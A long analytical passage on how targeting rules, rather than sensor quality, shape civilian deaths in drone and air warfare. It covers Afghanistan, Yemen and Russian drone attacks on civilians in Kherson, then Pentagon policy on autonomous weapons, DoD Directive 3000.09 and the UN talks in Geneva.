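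Lewis thinks these changes worked mainly because they left troops with fewer decisions to make under pressure, which is different from telling a drone crew to look harder. A crew that has watched a village for a week knows that men dig there at night when the water comes, and a unit with snipers on the roof may never ask the crew for a strike.

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths from air attacks fell from 552 to 359 and then to 171 over the same years. Less fighting or bombing does not explain the fall, since foreign troop numbers roughly doubled over the period and aircraft released about 5,000 bombs and missiles in both 2008 and 2010. Civilian deaths from air attacks therefore fell from about 11 per hundred weapons to between 3 and 4. These rates are rough because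 the counts of deaths and weapons do not cover exactly the same aircraft.

The timing of the fall in deaths fits the new rules, but other things changed too. With more ground troops, fewer small units may have called for emergency air support, which had caused many of the earlier deaths. The force also had more surveillance aircraft. No part of Afghanistan kept the old rules for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from McChrystal's directive, better planning or the reinforcements. The earlier directives failed, which suggests that an order achieves little unless commanders also change how they plan and train.

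An order also depends on the honesty and judgement of the people applying it. In September 2009, two months after the directive, a German colonel near Kunduz asked American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. He falsely told the pilots that his troops were in contact with the enemy. The pilots offered to fly low to scatter the crowd around the tankers before bombing, but he refused. Germany later paid the families of about 90 dead. German prosecutors accepted that the colonel, who relied on an informant, had believed everyone there was an insurgent. The Uruzgan convoy strike took place five months later, under the same directive.

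Lewis found no apparent harm to missions and no increase in friendly casualties under restrictive rules, although critics usually object that such rules get soldiers killed. He thinks missions went better in some settings. He had worked on the military's own studies of the question, and CNA's paper summarises their results without giving the data. A small harm to missions or soldiers would be hard to detect in a war that was changing so quickly.

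In some cases, troops could not get the help they asked for. In the Ganjgal valley in September 2009, officers repeatedly failed to provide artillery and air support to a trapped American and Afghan unit. Five Americans and several Afghans died. Survivors blamed the rules. The army's investigation blamed negligent officers, because the directive allowed fire in self-defence. Both may be partly right, since a cautious officer can read a rule as stricter than it is. When General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in 2010, he kept the limits but barred lower commanders from adding their own without his approval.

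### Near certainty

In May 2013 President Barack Obama set a stricter standard for counter-terrorism strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", in places such as Yemen and Somalia. Officials could approve a strike only with near certainty that the target was there and that no civilian would be killed or injured. Unlike the proportionality rule, this standard allowed no expected civilian deaths, so it largely removed the need to decide how many deaths a target justified. The White House also said that men of military age near a target did not automatically count as combatants.

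"Near certainty" describes what the people approving a strike believe, and they can be wrong. In January 2015, after hundreds of hours of surveillance, an American drone attacked an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. It killed two hostages nobody had seen, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The standard had no official numerical value. If it meant 95 per cent, and 100 strikes each only just met it, about five would still harm civilians.

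Later presidents changed the standard without any change in the cameras:

- **2017.** President Donald Trump replaced Obama's policy. Near certainty remained the general standard for civilians, but plans for particular countries could depart from it. A review under President Joe Biden found that some of them required near certainty only for women and children, and less for adult men.
- **2022.** Biden restored near certainty for everyone and required the president's approval to add a person to the list of targets.
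- **2025.** The second Trump administration dropped Biden's limits and gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to attack.

Suppose a crew watching a target sees an unknown man walk up to him. Under Obama's or Biden's rules, the crew should wait. Under some of the plans from Trump's first term, the same crew seeing the same thing could have fired. The crew is equally able to recognise a civilian in both cases, but the rules differ in how much doubt they allow before a strike.

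The effect of the near-certainty standard on civilian deaths is hard to measure. By outside counts, most of the fall in civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan came before Obama announced the rule in May 2013. Officials may have tightened their practice before the announcement, or they may have been attacking less often. In 2016 the US government estimated that 473 strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians, but it did not separate the years before the new standard from those after it. Outside groups put the number of civilian deaths several times higher.

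Strikes and civilian deaths both rose in Somalia after the United States loosened its targeting rules there. In March 2017 Trump declared part of the country an area of active hostilities. According to The Ploughshares Monitor's *Putting controls on remote warfare to protect civilians* (2019), officials from other agencies no longer had to vet a target in that area, and the target no longer had to be a threat to the United States. But Maven's software arrived in Somalia the same year, so the looser rules may not explain the whole rise.

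The Ploughshares Monitor also quotes a US general, Donald Bolduc, on how the military chose its targets. He said that in areas the military considered sympathetic to the armed group al-Shabaab, any man of military age seen with a known member was a legitimate target. US Africa Command denied that this was its standard. If Bolduc was right, an analyst who correctly saw a shopkeeper talking to a fighter would have had no reason to object.

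The official count of civilian deaths was a poor check on such rules. The Pentagon at first said that its strikes in Somalia had killed no civilians in two years. A commander relying on that figure would have concluded that the near-certainty standard was working perfectly. In April 2019 the Pentagon admitted to two deaths, but Amnesty International had counted at least 14 in five attacks.

### Kherson

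The rules in Afghanistan and Yemen were for people who were generally trying not to kill civilians. In Kherson, a Ukrainian city on the Dnipro river, Russian drone operators on the opposite bank have hunted civilians since July 2024. In *They are hunting us* (2025), the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that these attacks were war crimes and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

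The operators mostly used cheap commercial drones that they had adapted to drop explosives. Each pilot watched live video from the drone's camera, chose a target and released the explosive, so there was a human in the loop with an unusually close view. Most attacks took place in daylight. The victims included a hospital employee arriving at work and a woman walking her dog, who survived after she hid under a bush while two drones dropped explosives on either side of her. Many of the victims were older people who could not run fast enough.

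The Commission interviewed 91 people from the area and examined more than 300 videos, 124 of which it matched to a place. Many of the videos came from Russian Telegram channels that appeared to belong to the military units or to people close to them. The people running the channels set the videos to music and posted maps of a "red zone", announcing that drone teams would destroy any transport there. According to one post, any movement in the zone was a target.

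The Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the time and place of the attacks it investigated, and the targets included ambulances and fire engines. These findings weigh against the possible defense that the operators took cars in the red zone for military transport. A warning to leave an area also doesn't remove the legal protection of the people who stay. The red zone was based on the same inference as the plan to treat every ship left in a declared area of sea as hostile, but many people in Kherson had nowhere else to go.

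A later report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) extended the findings to more than 300 kilometres of the river and its estuary. Local authorities there counted over 200 dead and over 2,000 injured since July 2024. Drones often hovered over a neighbourhood before attacking. One woman said she could not hang laundry outside because it would show that people lived there. A sharper camera would have put her in more danger, because the operators were using signs of civilian life to find targets. In several attacks, one drone made a hole in a roof and another dropped an explosive through it to start a fire.

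The Commission attributes the attacks to an organised policy, not to a few cruel pilots. The operators and units it identified on the Russian-held bank all belonged to a group of forces under Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky. In July 2025 he briefed Russia's defence minister on a system for using the group's drones under a single plan. Several units attacked in the same way for more than a year, which would be hard to explain if their commanders had wanted them to stop. The videos cannot show what share of all Russian drone attacks deliberately targeted civilians, because the channels chose what to post.

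Russia does not recognise the Commission and had left 35 written requests from it unanswered by October 2025. The number had reached 41 by September 2026, according to *UN*, a report by Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026) for the news site Babel. Russian officials have said throughout the war that their forces do not attack civilians. They also accuse Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in occupied areas. The Commission tried to investigate these allegations but reached no conclusion, because it had no access to the territory, feared for the safety of witnesses and received no answers from Russia.

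The casualties have grown since then. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, with 89 per cent of these casualties in territory that Ukraine controlled. The United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026) records 64 killed and 539 injured in that month alone, the highest monthly total until then and about a fifth of the total for the first 38 months of the war. The latest monthly count is 68 killed and 380 injured, from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026). These totals include mistakes as well as deliberate attacks, and the UN can verify very few of the casualties that Russia reports on its side of the front.

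In October 2026 the two sides observed a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson. While it lasted, the UN mission recorded no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in Kherson region, though mines still caused some. Over the whole month, 6 civilians died in the region and 105 were injured. In September, Kherson city alone had 16 dead and 202 injured, according to LB.ua's *Місія ООН* (2026). The UN mission says only that the ceasefire may partly explain the fall. But the drones, cameras and pilots were presumably much the same in both months, and the main change was in the pilots' orders.

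A drone that attacked only objects it recognised as military vehicles would have spared the woman with the dog, so supporters of autonomous weapons could cite Kherson as evidence for Arkin's view that a machine without hatred would behave better. But the commanders who wanted to empty the river bank would also have chosen the drone's settings, and they could have set it to attack anything that moved in the red zone. Unlike a drone, a human pilot has a conscience and can refuse an order to kill civilians. This is a real argument for having one, though too few pilots did so in Kherson to stop the attacks.

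### Two campaigns in Yemen

Kherson is an extreme case, and the effect of orders is harder to isolate when an armed force is not trying to kill civilians. The United States bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, in two campaigns that killed very different numbers of civilians. Outside monitors recorded 931 American and British strikes in 2024 and early 2025, which killed 21 civilians. From March to May 2025, the United States carried out more than 339 strikes, which killed at least 238 civilians. The monitoring group Airwars, counting separately, found that the second campaign killed at least 224.

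On these figures, the first campaign killed one civilian for every 44 strikes, and the second killed about seven for every ten strikes, about 31 times the rate. The comparison is inexact. US Central Command said in late April 2025 that it had already hit more than 800 targets, so one "strike" in the monitors' count may include several targets. The Houthis also control access to the places hit and have reasons to conceal their fighters' deaths.

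Two attacks caused well over half of the deaths in the second campaign. One, on the Ras Isa fuel port, killed more than 80 people, many of them port workers and lorry drivers. The other hit a detention centre in Saada and killed more than 60 African migrants. Even without them, the rate would have been more than ten times that of the first campaign.

Maven was in use during both campaigns, so its use alone does not explain the difference in civilian deaths. In February 2024, during the campaign with few civilian deaths, an official at Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to find rocket launchers in Yemen. Nobody has published which strikes in 2025 used it, or how.

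The targets were also different. The first campaign mostly attacked radars, launchers and weapon stores in response to Houthi attacks on ships. The second also went after Houthi leaders, who live in cities, and the movement's sources of money. Central Command said it had attacked the port of Ras Isa to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue. The deaths there followed from the decision to attack a working port. The planners had identified the port correctly, so a better detector would not have changed the result.

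At about the same time, the Trump administration gave commanders more freedom to attack without asking the White House. Because the rules and the targets changed together, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed, or support a conclusion about AI. But it is evidence that human approval alone is not enough to keep civilian deaths low. As far as anyone knows, people approved the strikes in both campaigns, and the rate of civilian deaths still differed at least tenfold.

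### The Pentagon since 2025

The civilian-harm team at Central Command, which had almost disappeared by the time of the Minab strike, was part of a larger programme that Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, approved in August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike. The programme put specialists in the main commands, set common procedures for investigating reports of civilian deaths, and created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and train staff. In effect, it was an attempt to preserve the lessons that the force in Afghanistan had learned in 2009. The American military had forgotten such lessons before. CNA reports that troops in Iraq changed their checkpoint procedures in 2005 to protect civilians, but forces in Afghanistan, who had the same problem, did not adopt the changes.

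Early in 2025 the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth moved to close the programme's policy office and the centre. Congress had written the centre into law, so cutting its staff was easier than abolishing it. Hegseth also dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force, saying he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, published by Common Dreams, an outlet critical of the administration, calls the result a dismantling of the department's efforts to reduce civilian harm.

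Hegseth wants "maximum lethality" and has attacked what he calls "stupid rules of engagement". In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, he promised to "untie the hands of our warfighters". His 2024 book describes a military lawyer in Iraq who told Hegseth's platoon not to shoot a man carrying a rocket launcher until the man aimed it at them. Hegseth writes that he told his soldiers to ignore this advice. He believes such rules make soldiers hesitate, which gets them killed and prolongs wars.

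This is a serious argument for infantry under fire, and Ganjgal shows that soldiers can die when help doesn't come. It is much weaker for a drone crew on another continent or for planners preparing a list of buildings, unless friendly troops are in danger near the target. The officers who approved the school in Minab as a target were in no immediate danger from anyone there. The argument also conflicts with Lewis's finding that the changes in Afghanistan had no apparent downside. The Pentagon has not published evidence that the civilian-harm programme delayed attacks or led to American deaths. Releasing any such evidence would be the most direct way to answer its critics.

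Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that focusing only on maximum lethality is "inherently incompatible with civilian protection". That is true if "only" is literal, since every precaution means letting some targets go. Hegseth could reply that the law of war still applies, but the law permits much that the near-certainty standard did not.

In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that the military would soon have a new command for autonomous warfare. Its officers will have to decide what confidence level the software must reach before it attacks, where it may search and which objects it may hit. A human pilot can hold fire even when a loose rule permits an attack, but the officers' choices for an autonomous weapon apply to every drone that carries the software.

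## How the human role could shrink, step by step

An army can hand over a pilot's work to a drone one part at a time. Each time, someone who used to judge the risk to civilians while watching the target has to judge it earlier, without seeing what the drone will find. A longer gap between that judgement and the explosion leaves more time for the situation to change.

### Six steps from pilot to software

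Suppose the enemy moves artillery shells by lorry along a road that passes a village. In the simplest arrangement, a pilot watches a lorry through the drone's camera and steers the drone into it. A commander has already decided that ammunition lorries on this road are worth attacking, but the pilot judges whether this lorry is one of them and checks who is near it. If a child runs into the road, the pilot can turn the drone away until the last second or two, as long as the radio link holds.

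With last-mile autonomy, the pilot marks the lorry and the software keeps the drone aimed at it. The pilot still identifies the target, but now has to predict who will be near it when the drone arrives. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. In that time the lorry can reach the village or stop beside a bus, or the software can lose it behind a house and follow a tractor instead. The pilot can break off the attack unless jamming has cut the link.

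Ukraine routinely uses last-mile autonomy. Its defence ministry said in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, Hindustan Times reports. In tests that month, each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said that a person decides whether to use the technology.

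Hitting a moving vehicle is a demanding test of steering, but the reported requirements don't include a civilian vehicle that the drone must avoid. A pass therefore does not show that the software can tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The tenfold rise is also hard to interpret without the starting number. An army can report ten times as many hits by fitting the same software to ten times as many drones, and the ministry's figure does not include AI-guided drones that hit the wrong thing.

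In the next step, software searches the road and proposes lorries, and a human operator approves or rejects each one just before the strike. An army can do this without last-mile autonomy, as the Americans did with Maven. Planners decide beforehand what the software should look for and how confident it must be, and these settings determine which lorries the operator sees. But weeks may pass between choosing the settings and the attack. By then the enemy may have begun to move shells in farm lorries, so the software proposes more farmers.

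A much larger change comes when a person approves a type of target, an area and a time instead of a particular lorry. The drone is then an autonomous weapon. The commander might let it attack military lorries on six kilometres of road until noon. Those settings have to cover everything the pilot used to judge on the spot, including what each vehicle is, who is near it and whether destroying it justifies the risk to them. The Russian operators who sent drones to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia seem to have made this kind of choice.

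A short time limit makes the commander's judgement much safer. If a civilian vehicle uses the road once every two hours on average, at random times, there is a 92 per cent chance that none will appear during a ten-minute search. For a six-hour search, the chance is 5 per cent.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as a move from control to command. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and lets subordinates work out the details. Hepworth and colleagues want to adapt this model to machines because they think closer human control would hold back increasingly autonomous robots.

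A detector with a list of vehicle types does not understand an order's purpose as a sergeant would. A sergeant told to stop ammunition reaching the guns would see that the commander did not mean a lorry full of evacuees, even if it was the right model on the right road. Hepworth and colleagues themselves conclude that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. An army can partly make up for the software's lack of understanding by programming the drone to refer the decision to a person whenever it detects something outside its instructions, such as people in the back of a lorry.

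If a person can only abort an attack, the drone attacks without waiting for approval. A supervisor has to notice the evacuees and react before impact, so planners have to decide in advance how many drones one supervisor can watch. Suppose one supervisor watches ten drones, each drone attacks once every ten minutes on average, and the supervisor has 18 seconds to stop each attack. Another drone will start an attack during nearly a quarter of those 18-second periods.

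In the last step, nobody can intervene after launch. The commander has to foresee every change that would lead a person to call off the attack, such as a surrender, a family on the road or a ceasefire that begins while the drone is in the air. Artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, but it usually lands within a minute or two, near a point they chose. A drone that searches one field for two minutes is not very different from a shell, but one that searches a district all day is far more likely to encounter a change the commander did not foresee.

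### Starting where civilians are rare

In his paper for CNA, Lewis calls his proposal to begin under water and in air defence a "crawl-walk-run" approach. States would also start with types of target that are easy to tell from civilian objects, such as missiles, combat aircraft and armoured vehicles.

Lewis points out that armies already restrict weapons according to where they will be used. In 2017 the United States dropped the bomb nicknamed the Mother of All Bombs in a part of Afghanistan where it expected no civilians. Using it in a crowded city would have been a very different decision. He complains that treaty negotiators have instead concentrated on the hardest case, which is telling insurgents from civilians in a city.

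His order makes sense as a ranking of danger to civilians. Few civilians travel under water, and an incoming missile has nobody aboard and may leave no time for a person to approve the shot. But a torpedo that attacks surface ships may come across ferries and fishing boats, and air defence crews share the sky with airliners, as the *Vincennes* disaster showed.

Lewis himself warns that friendly fire remains a danger in air defence. In April 2003, a Patriot system classified an American jet over Iraq as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the launchers to their operating mode without examining the track, and a few seconds later the system fired and shot down the jet. An early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly. Lewis lists several earlier decisions that might have saved the pilot. For example, planners could have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and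 the Patriot's operators could have checked their data against the early-warning aircraft's.

Only some of what an army learns in an easy setting applies in a harder one. A year of underwater patrols can show whether a weapon stays inside its area, switches off on time and leaves usable records, but not whether its software will mistake a spade for a rifle. An army that moves from targeting submarines to targeting lorries therefore has to test recognition from the beginning, however good its record under water.

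Lewis also draws a lesson from early self-driving cars. One study found that they were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but did not anticipate other drivers' mistakes. A weapon that assumes everyone has obeyed an order to evacuate could fail in the same way.

### Open sea, evacuated front, inhabited town

On the open sea, planners can often count the ships in an area before a weapon enters it. Ships are large and slow, and big merchant vessels normally broadcast their identity by radio. If tests showed that the software could recognise one class of warship, a commander could reasonably let it attack that class for a few hours in an area under surveillance.

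The American idea of treating anything still afloat in a declared section of sea as hostile relies much more on the boundary, because the software would not have to recognise the ship at all. Small fishing boats may not broadcast their position or hear the warning. The law also protects shipwrecked sailors, so a second drone should not attack a sinking ship whose crew has stopped fighting.

An evacuated front is harder to keep empty, because some residents stay and others come back to feed animals or fetch relatives. Suppose surveillance drones film 300 people there and investigators establish that all of them are soldiers. By the same calculation used for the number of error-free tests, up to 1 per cent of the people in the area could still be civilians, and even that estimate may be out of date by the next day.

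The evidence may be good enough to let software attack tanks during a short search, since civilians do not drive them. Letting it attack lorries would require better evidence, because families also flee in them. Software that attacks people would have to recognise medics, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender, as well as any remaining civilians, and no published test shows that it can.

In an inhabited town, a commander who approves a type of target cannot know who will be beside it when the drone finds it, and the drone's camera cannot show who is indoors. On present evidence, a person should still choose each ground target. Software can search for possible targets, steer towards the chosen one, and stop the drone if it detects people nearby. Interceptors can have more freedom over the same town because they attack drones with nobody aboard, although planners must still consider where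 the wreckage will fall.

### What should come before each step

Lewis does not say what results would justify moving from one setting to the next. The table gives one possible answer for the steps in the human role, based on how people and software have failed.

| Change | Evidence needed first | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Software follows a target that a person has picked | Trials in traffic, in which it stays on the right vehicle and ignores similar ones; records of what drones hit after losing the link | It switches targets, or hits bystanders whom a pilot would have avoided |
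| Software proposes and a person approves | Rates of missed targets and false alarms in the same terrain and weather; the share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Reviewers catch fewer errors, or the enemy changes its vehicles |
| A person approves a type, an area and a time | An error rate below the break-even limit for each type of target; a recent, independent count of civilians in the area | Civilians appear where planners expected none, or developers change the software |
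| A person can only abort | Timed trials in which supervisors stop planted wrong attacks while watching the full number of drones | Supervisors react too late, or have to watch more drones |
| Nobody can intervene | The same results with the link cut; proof that the software stops for surrender, bystanders and other changes that would stop a person | It misses such a change, or the army might need to recall the drone |

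An army can collect much of this evidence by running the software alongside its pilots without letting it fire. The system records what it would have attacked, and investigators later compare its choices with the pilots' and determine which were correct. The trial adds no danger to civilians and tests the software in the weather, traffic and camouflage of the real war. It must include targets the pilots rejected, to show whether the software would have killed people the pilots spared.

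Commanders also need to know how many mistakes should end the experiment. Suppose tests support the claim that one attack in 1,000 hits the wrong object. One mistake in the first 500 attacks would be weak evidence against it, because at that rate there is a 39 per cent chance of at least one. The chance of three or more is about 1.4 per cent, so after three mistakes in those 500 attacks the army should conclude that the claim does not hold in the field. A single mistaken attack on a school should suspend the software at once, because many more people could die while the army waits for better statistics.

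An army should set these limits before it fields the weapon and let each permission expire unless someone renews it. Otherwise a commander in battle will be tempted to explain away mistakes. The Cipher Brief recommends a written statement for each type of mission, giving the human role, the reasons for it and the risks the army accepts. Investigators could later compare that statement with what happened.

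All of this depends on somebody monitoring the weapon once it is in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The agency questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. But the Pentagon office that helps teach its guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

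### What drives the change in practice

Armed forces are already reducing the human role, mostly for reasons unrelated to how well software recognises civilians. In Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. A drone that needs no radio link can keep flying despite the jamming, and no signal reveals where its operator is.

Jamming does not always force an army to give up human control. Russia was the first to use drones on a large scale that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, so the pilot can still see the drone's video and steer it. However, the cable restricts where the drone can fly. Last-mile autonomy avoids that restriction and still leaves the choice of target to a person.

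Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents human control. Jamming is a dangerous criterion for handing over the choice, because the drone starts choosing wherever the enemy has a jammer, whether or not civilians are there. Ukraine's reported autonomous trials in occupied Crimea were at least aimed at particular kinds of objects.

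Heavy losses among drone operators are another reason for the change. The Cipher Brief reports that a wounded soldier may wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation. He said Ukraine had to get drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy.

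The first of these goals protects operators without taking away their judgement. In late 2025, armed ground robots held Ukrainian front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safety. But remote control does not solve the shortage of people, because each machine still needs somebody's attention. The shortage gives Ukraine a strong military reason to let one person supervise many drones, even if the software is no better than a pilot at recognising civilians.

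American planners put more weight on speed. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 says that a person initiates actions in current systems, but it expects AI to initiate them later under human monitoring. The doctrine says that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require fully autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may be true now, but it does not contradict a plan to give AI a larger role later.

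In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to establish a pathway to an autonomous warfare command by 1 October 2027, though the command is still only a concept. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that his memorandum calls for a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with authority over its own operational tests. Controlling the tests could help the command fix faults faster, but the people who want to field a weapon would also help judge whether it was ready.

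Under another memorandum from the same week, officials should treat delay as a risk when they approve defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that they should issue interim approvals where tests indicate a low or manageable risk. This approach suits interceptors, because they target machines and a late defence can lead to deaths. It would be a poor model for weapons that attack vehicles or people, because a hasty approval could endanger civilians who may gain nothing from the speed.

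Semafor, summarising the *Financial Times*, reported in June 2026 that British defence officials were also considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries were discussing similar changes.

The official's argument is about military disadvantage. If an enemy's drones react in a second while British drones wait for a person to decide, British troops may die. That is a serious reason to automate the troops' defence against drones, but it is not evidence that British software can recognise civilians. Britain must also meet its own legal duties, even if its enemy is indifferent to civilian deaths.

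Earlier British policy on autonomous weapons might also make dropping the requirement look like less of a break than it would be. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but it defined an autonomous system as one that could understand higher-level intent and direction. Lundgren and Wood object that this covers very few machines. A drone that used a list of images to find and attack tanks might not have met the definition. Doctrine from 2022 uses a somewhat broader definition and still says that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop any.

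### The American directive

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose latest known text dates from January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each strike. The Arms Control Association points out that the directive does not define the appropriate level, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. The flexible wording is partly justified, since a missile interceptor and a drone over a town need different rules, but it also lets an army describe almost any arrangement as appropriate.

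The directive is more exact about procedure. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input. A substantial change in its software, mission, surroundings or targets requires a new review, so officials who approved a drone to attack tanks in a desert would have to review it again before it was used in a town.

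Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised ones that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects. This exemption fits Lewis's advice to begin with air defence. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are also exempt, even if software found all the targets and the operator has only seconds to look at each.

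CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This would close a gap, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in saying that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific tests for it, since the 2023 text requires the Pentagon's chief AI officer to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons. The claim is closer to the truth for software that only proposes targets to an analyst.

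On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House argues that bureaucracy has slowed the adoption of AI while competitors field autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians, but gives no figures for the claim about civilians. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and orders officials to draw up standard methods for testing it.

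A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He feared that adversaries might trick poorly tested weapons into causing such incidents, so that allies would stop letting American forces use their bases or airspace. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to reducing civilian harm. The update was due on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished it. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

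### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In early September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons and sets out limits on them. According to Lundgren and Wood, the definition covers weapons that can, without intervention by an operator, identify, select and attack a target in a way that results in loss of life. They consider this too broad because it could include an interceptor whose falling debris kills someone. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group had earlier replaced the term "meaningful human control" with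 "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The newer term leaves governments much the same freedom as the American directive, because they can disagree about what each context requires.

The member states then met for a week and reached a compromise on 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to develop an international instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting formal negotiations, but the conference did not agree.

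Supporters of binding rules want them adopted before autonomous weapons become too common to regulate. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Under its proposal, a commander could still send an autonomous drone to search for tanks, within limits, but not for soldiers. The ban on targeting people fits the evidence that they are the hardest targets to classify, though it would also protect soldiers in places with no civilians. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

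*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that activists blamed the United States and Russia for blocking stronger language, and that both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons. Some governments also resist new rules because they believe the existing law of war is enough, since it already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. The American memorandum adds the fear that rivals would ignore limits that the United States observed.

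Any treaty would be hard to verify. As Hindustan Times points out, a drone that follows a person's chosen target and one that chooses for itself can have the same body, camera and computer, and differ only in their software. Inspectors might be able to tell them apart only from the wreckage after a strike, and only if the software was readable. A treaty could require states to keep records of each attack, but the states would have to agree to let outsiders see them.

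The expert group's two years end in 2028. By then the Pentagon is due to have reviewed its directive at least once more.
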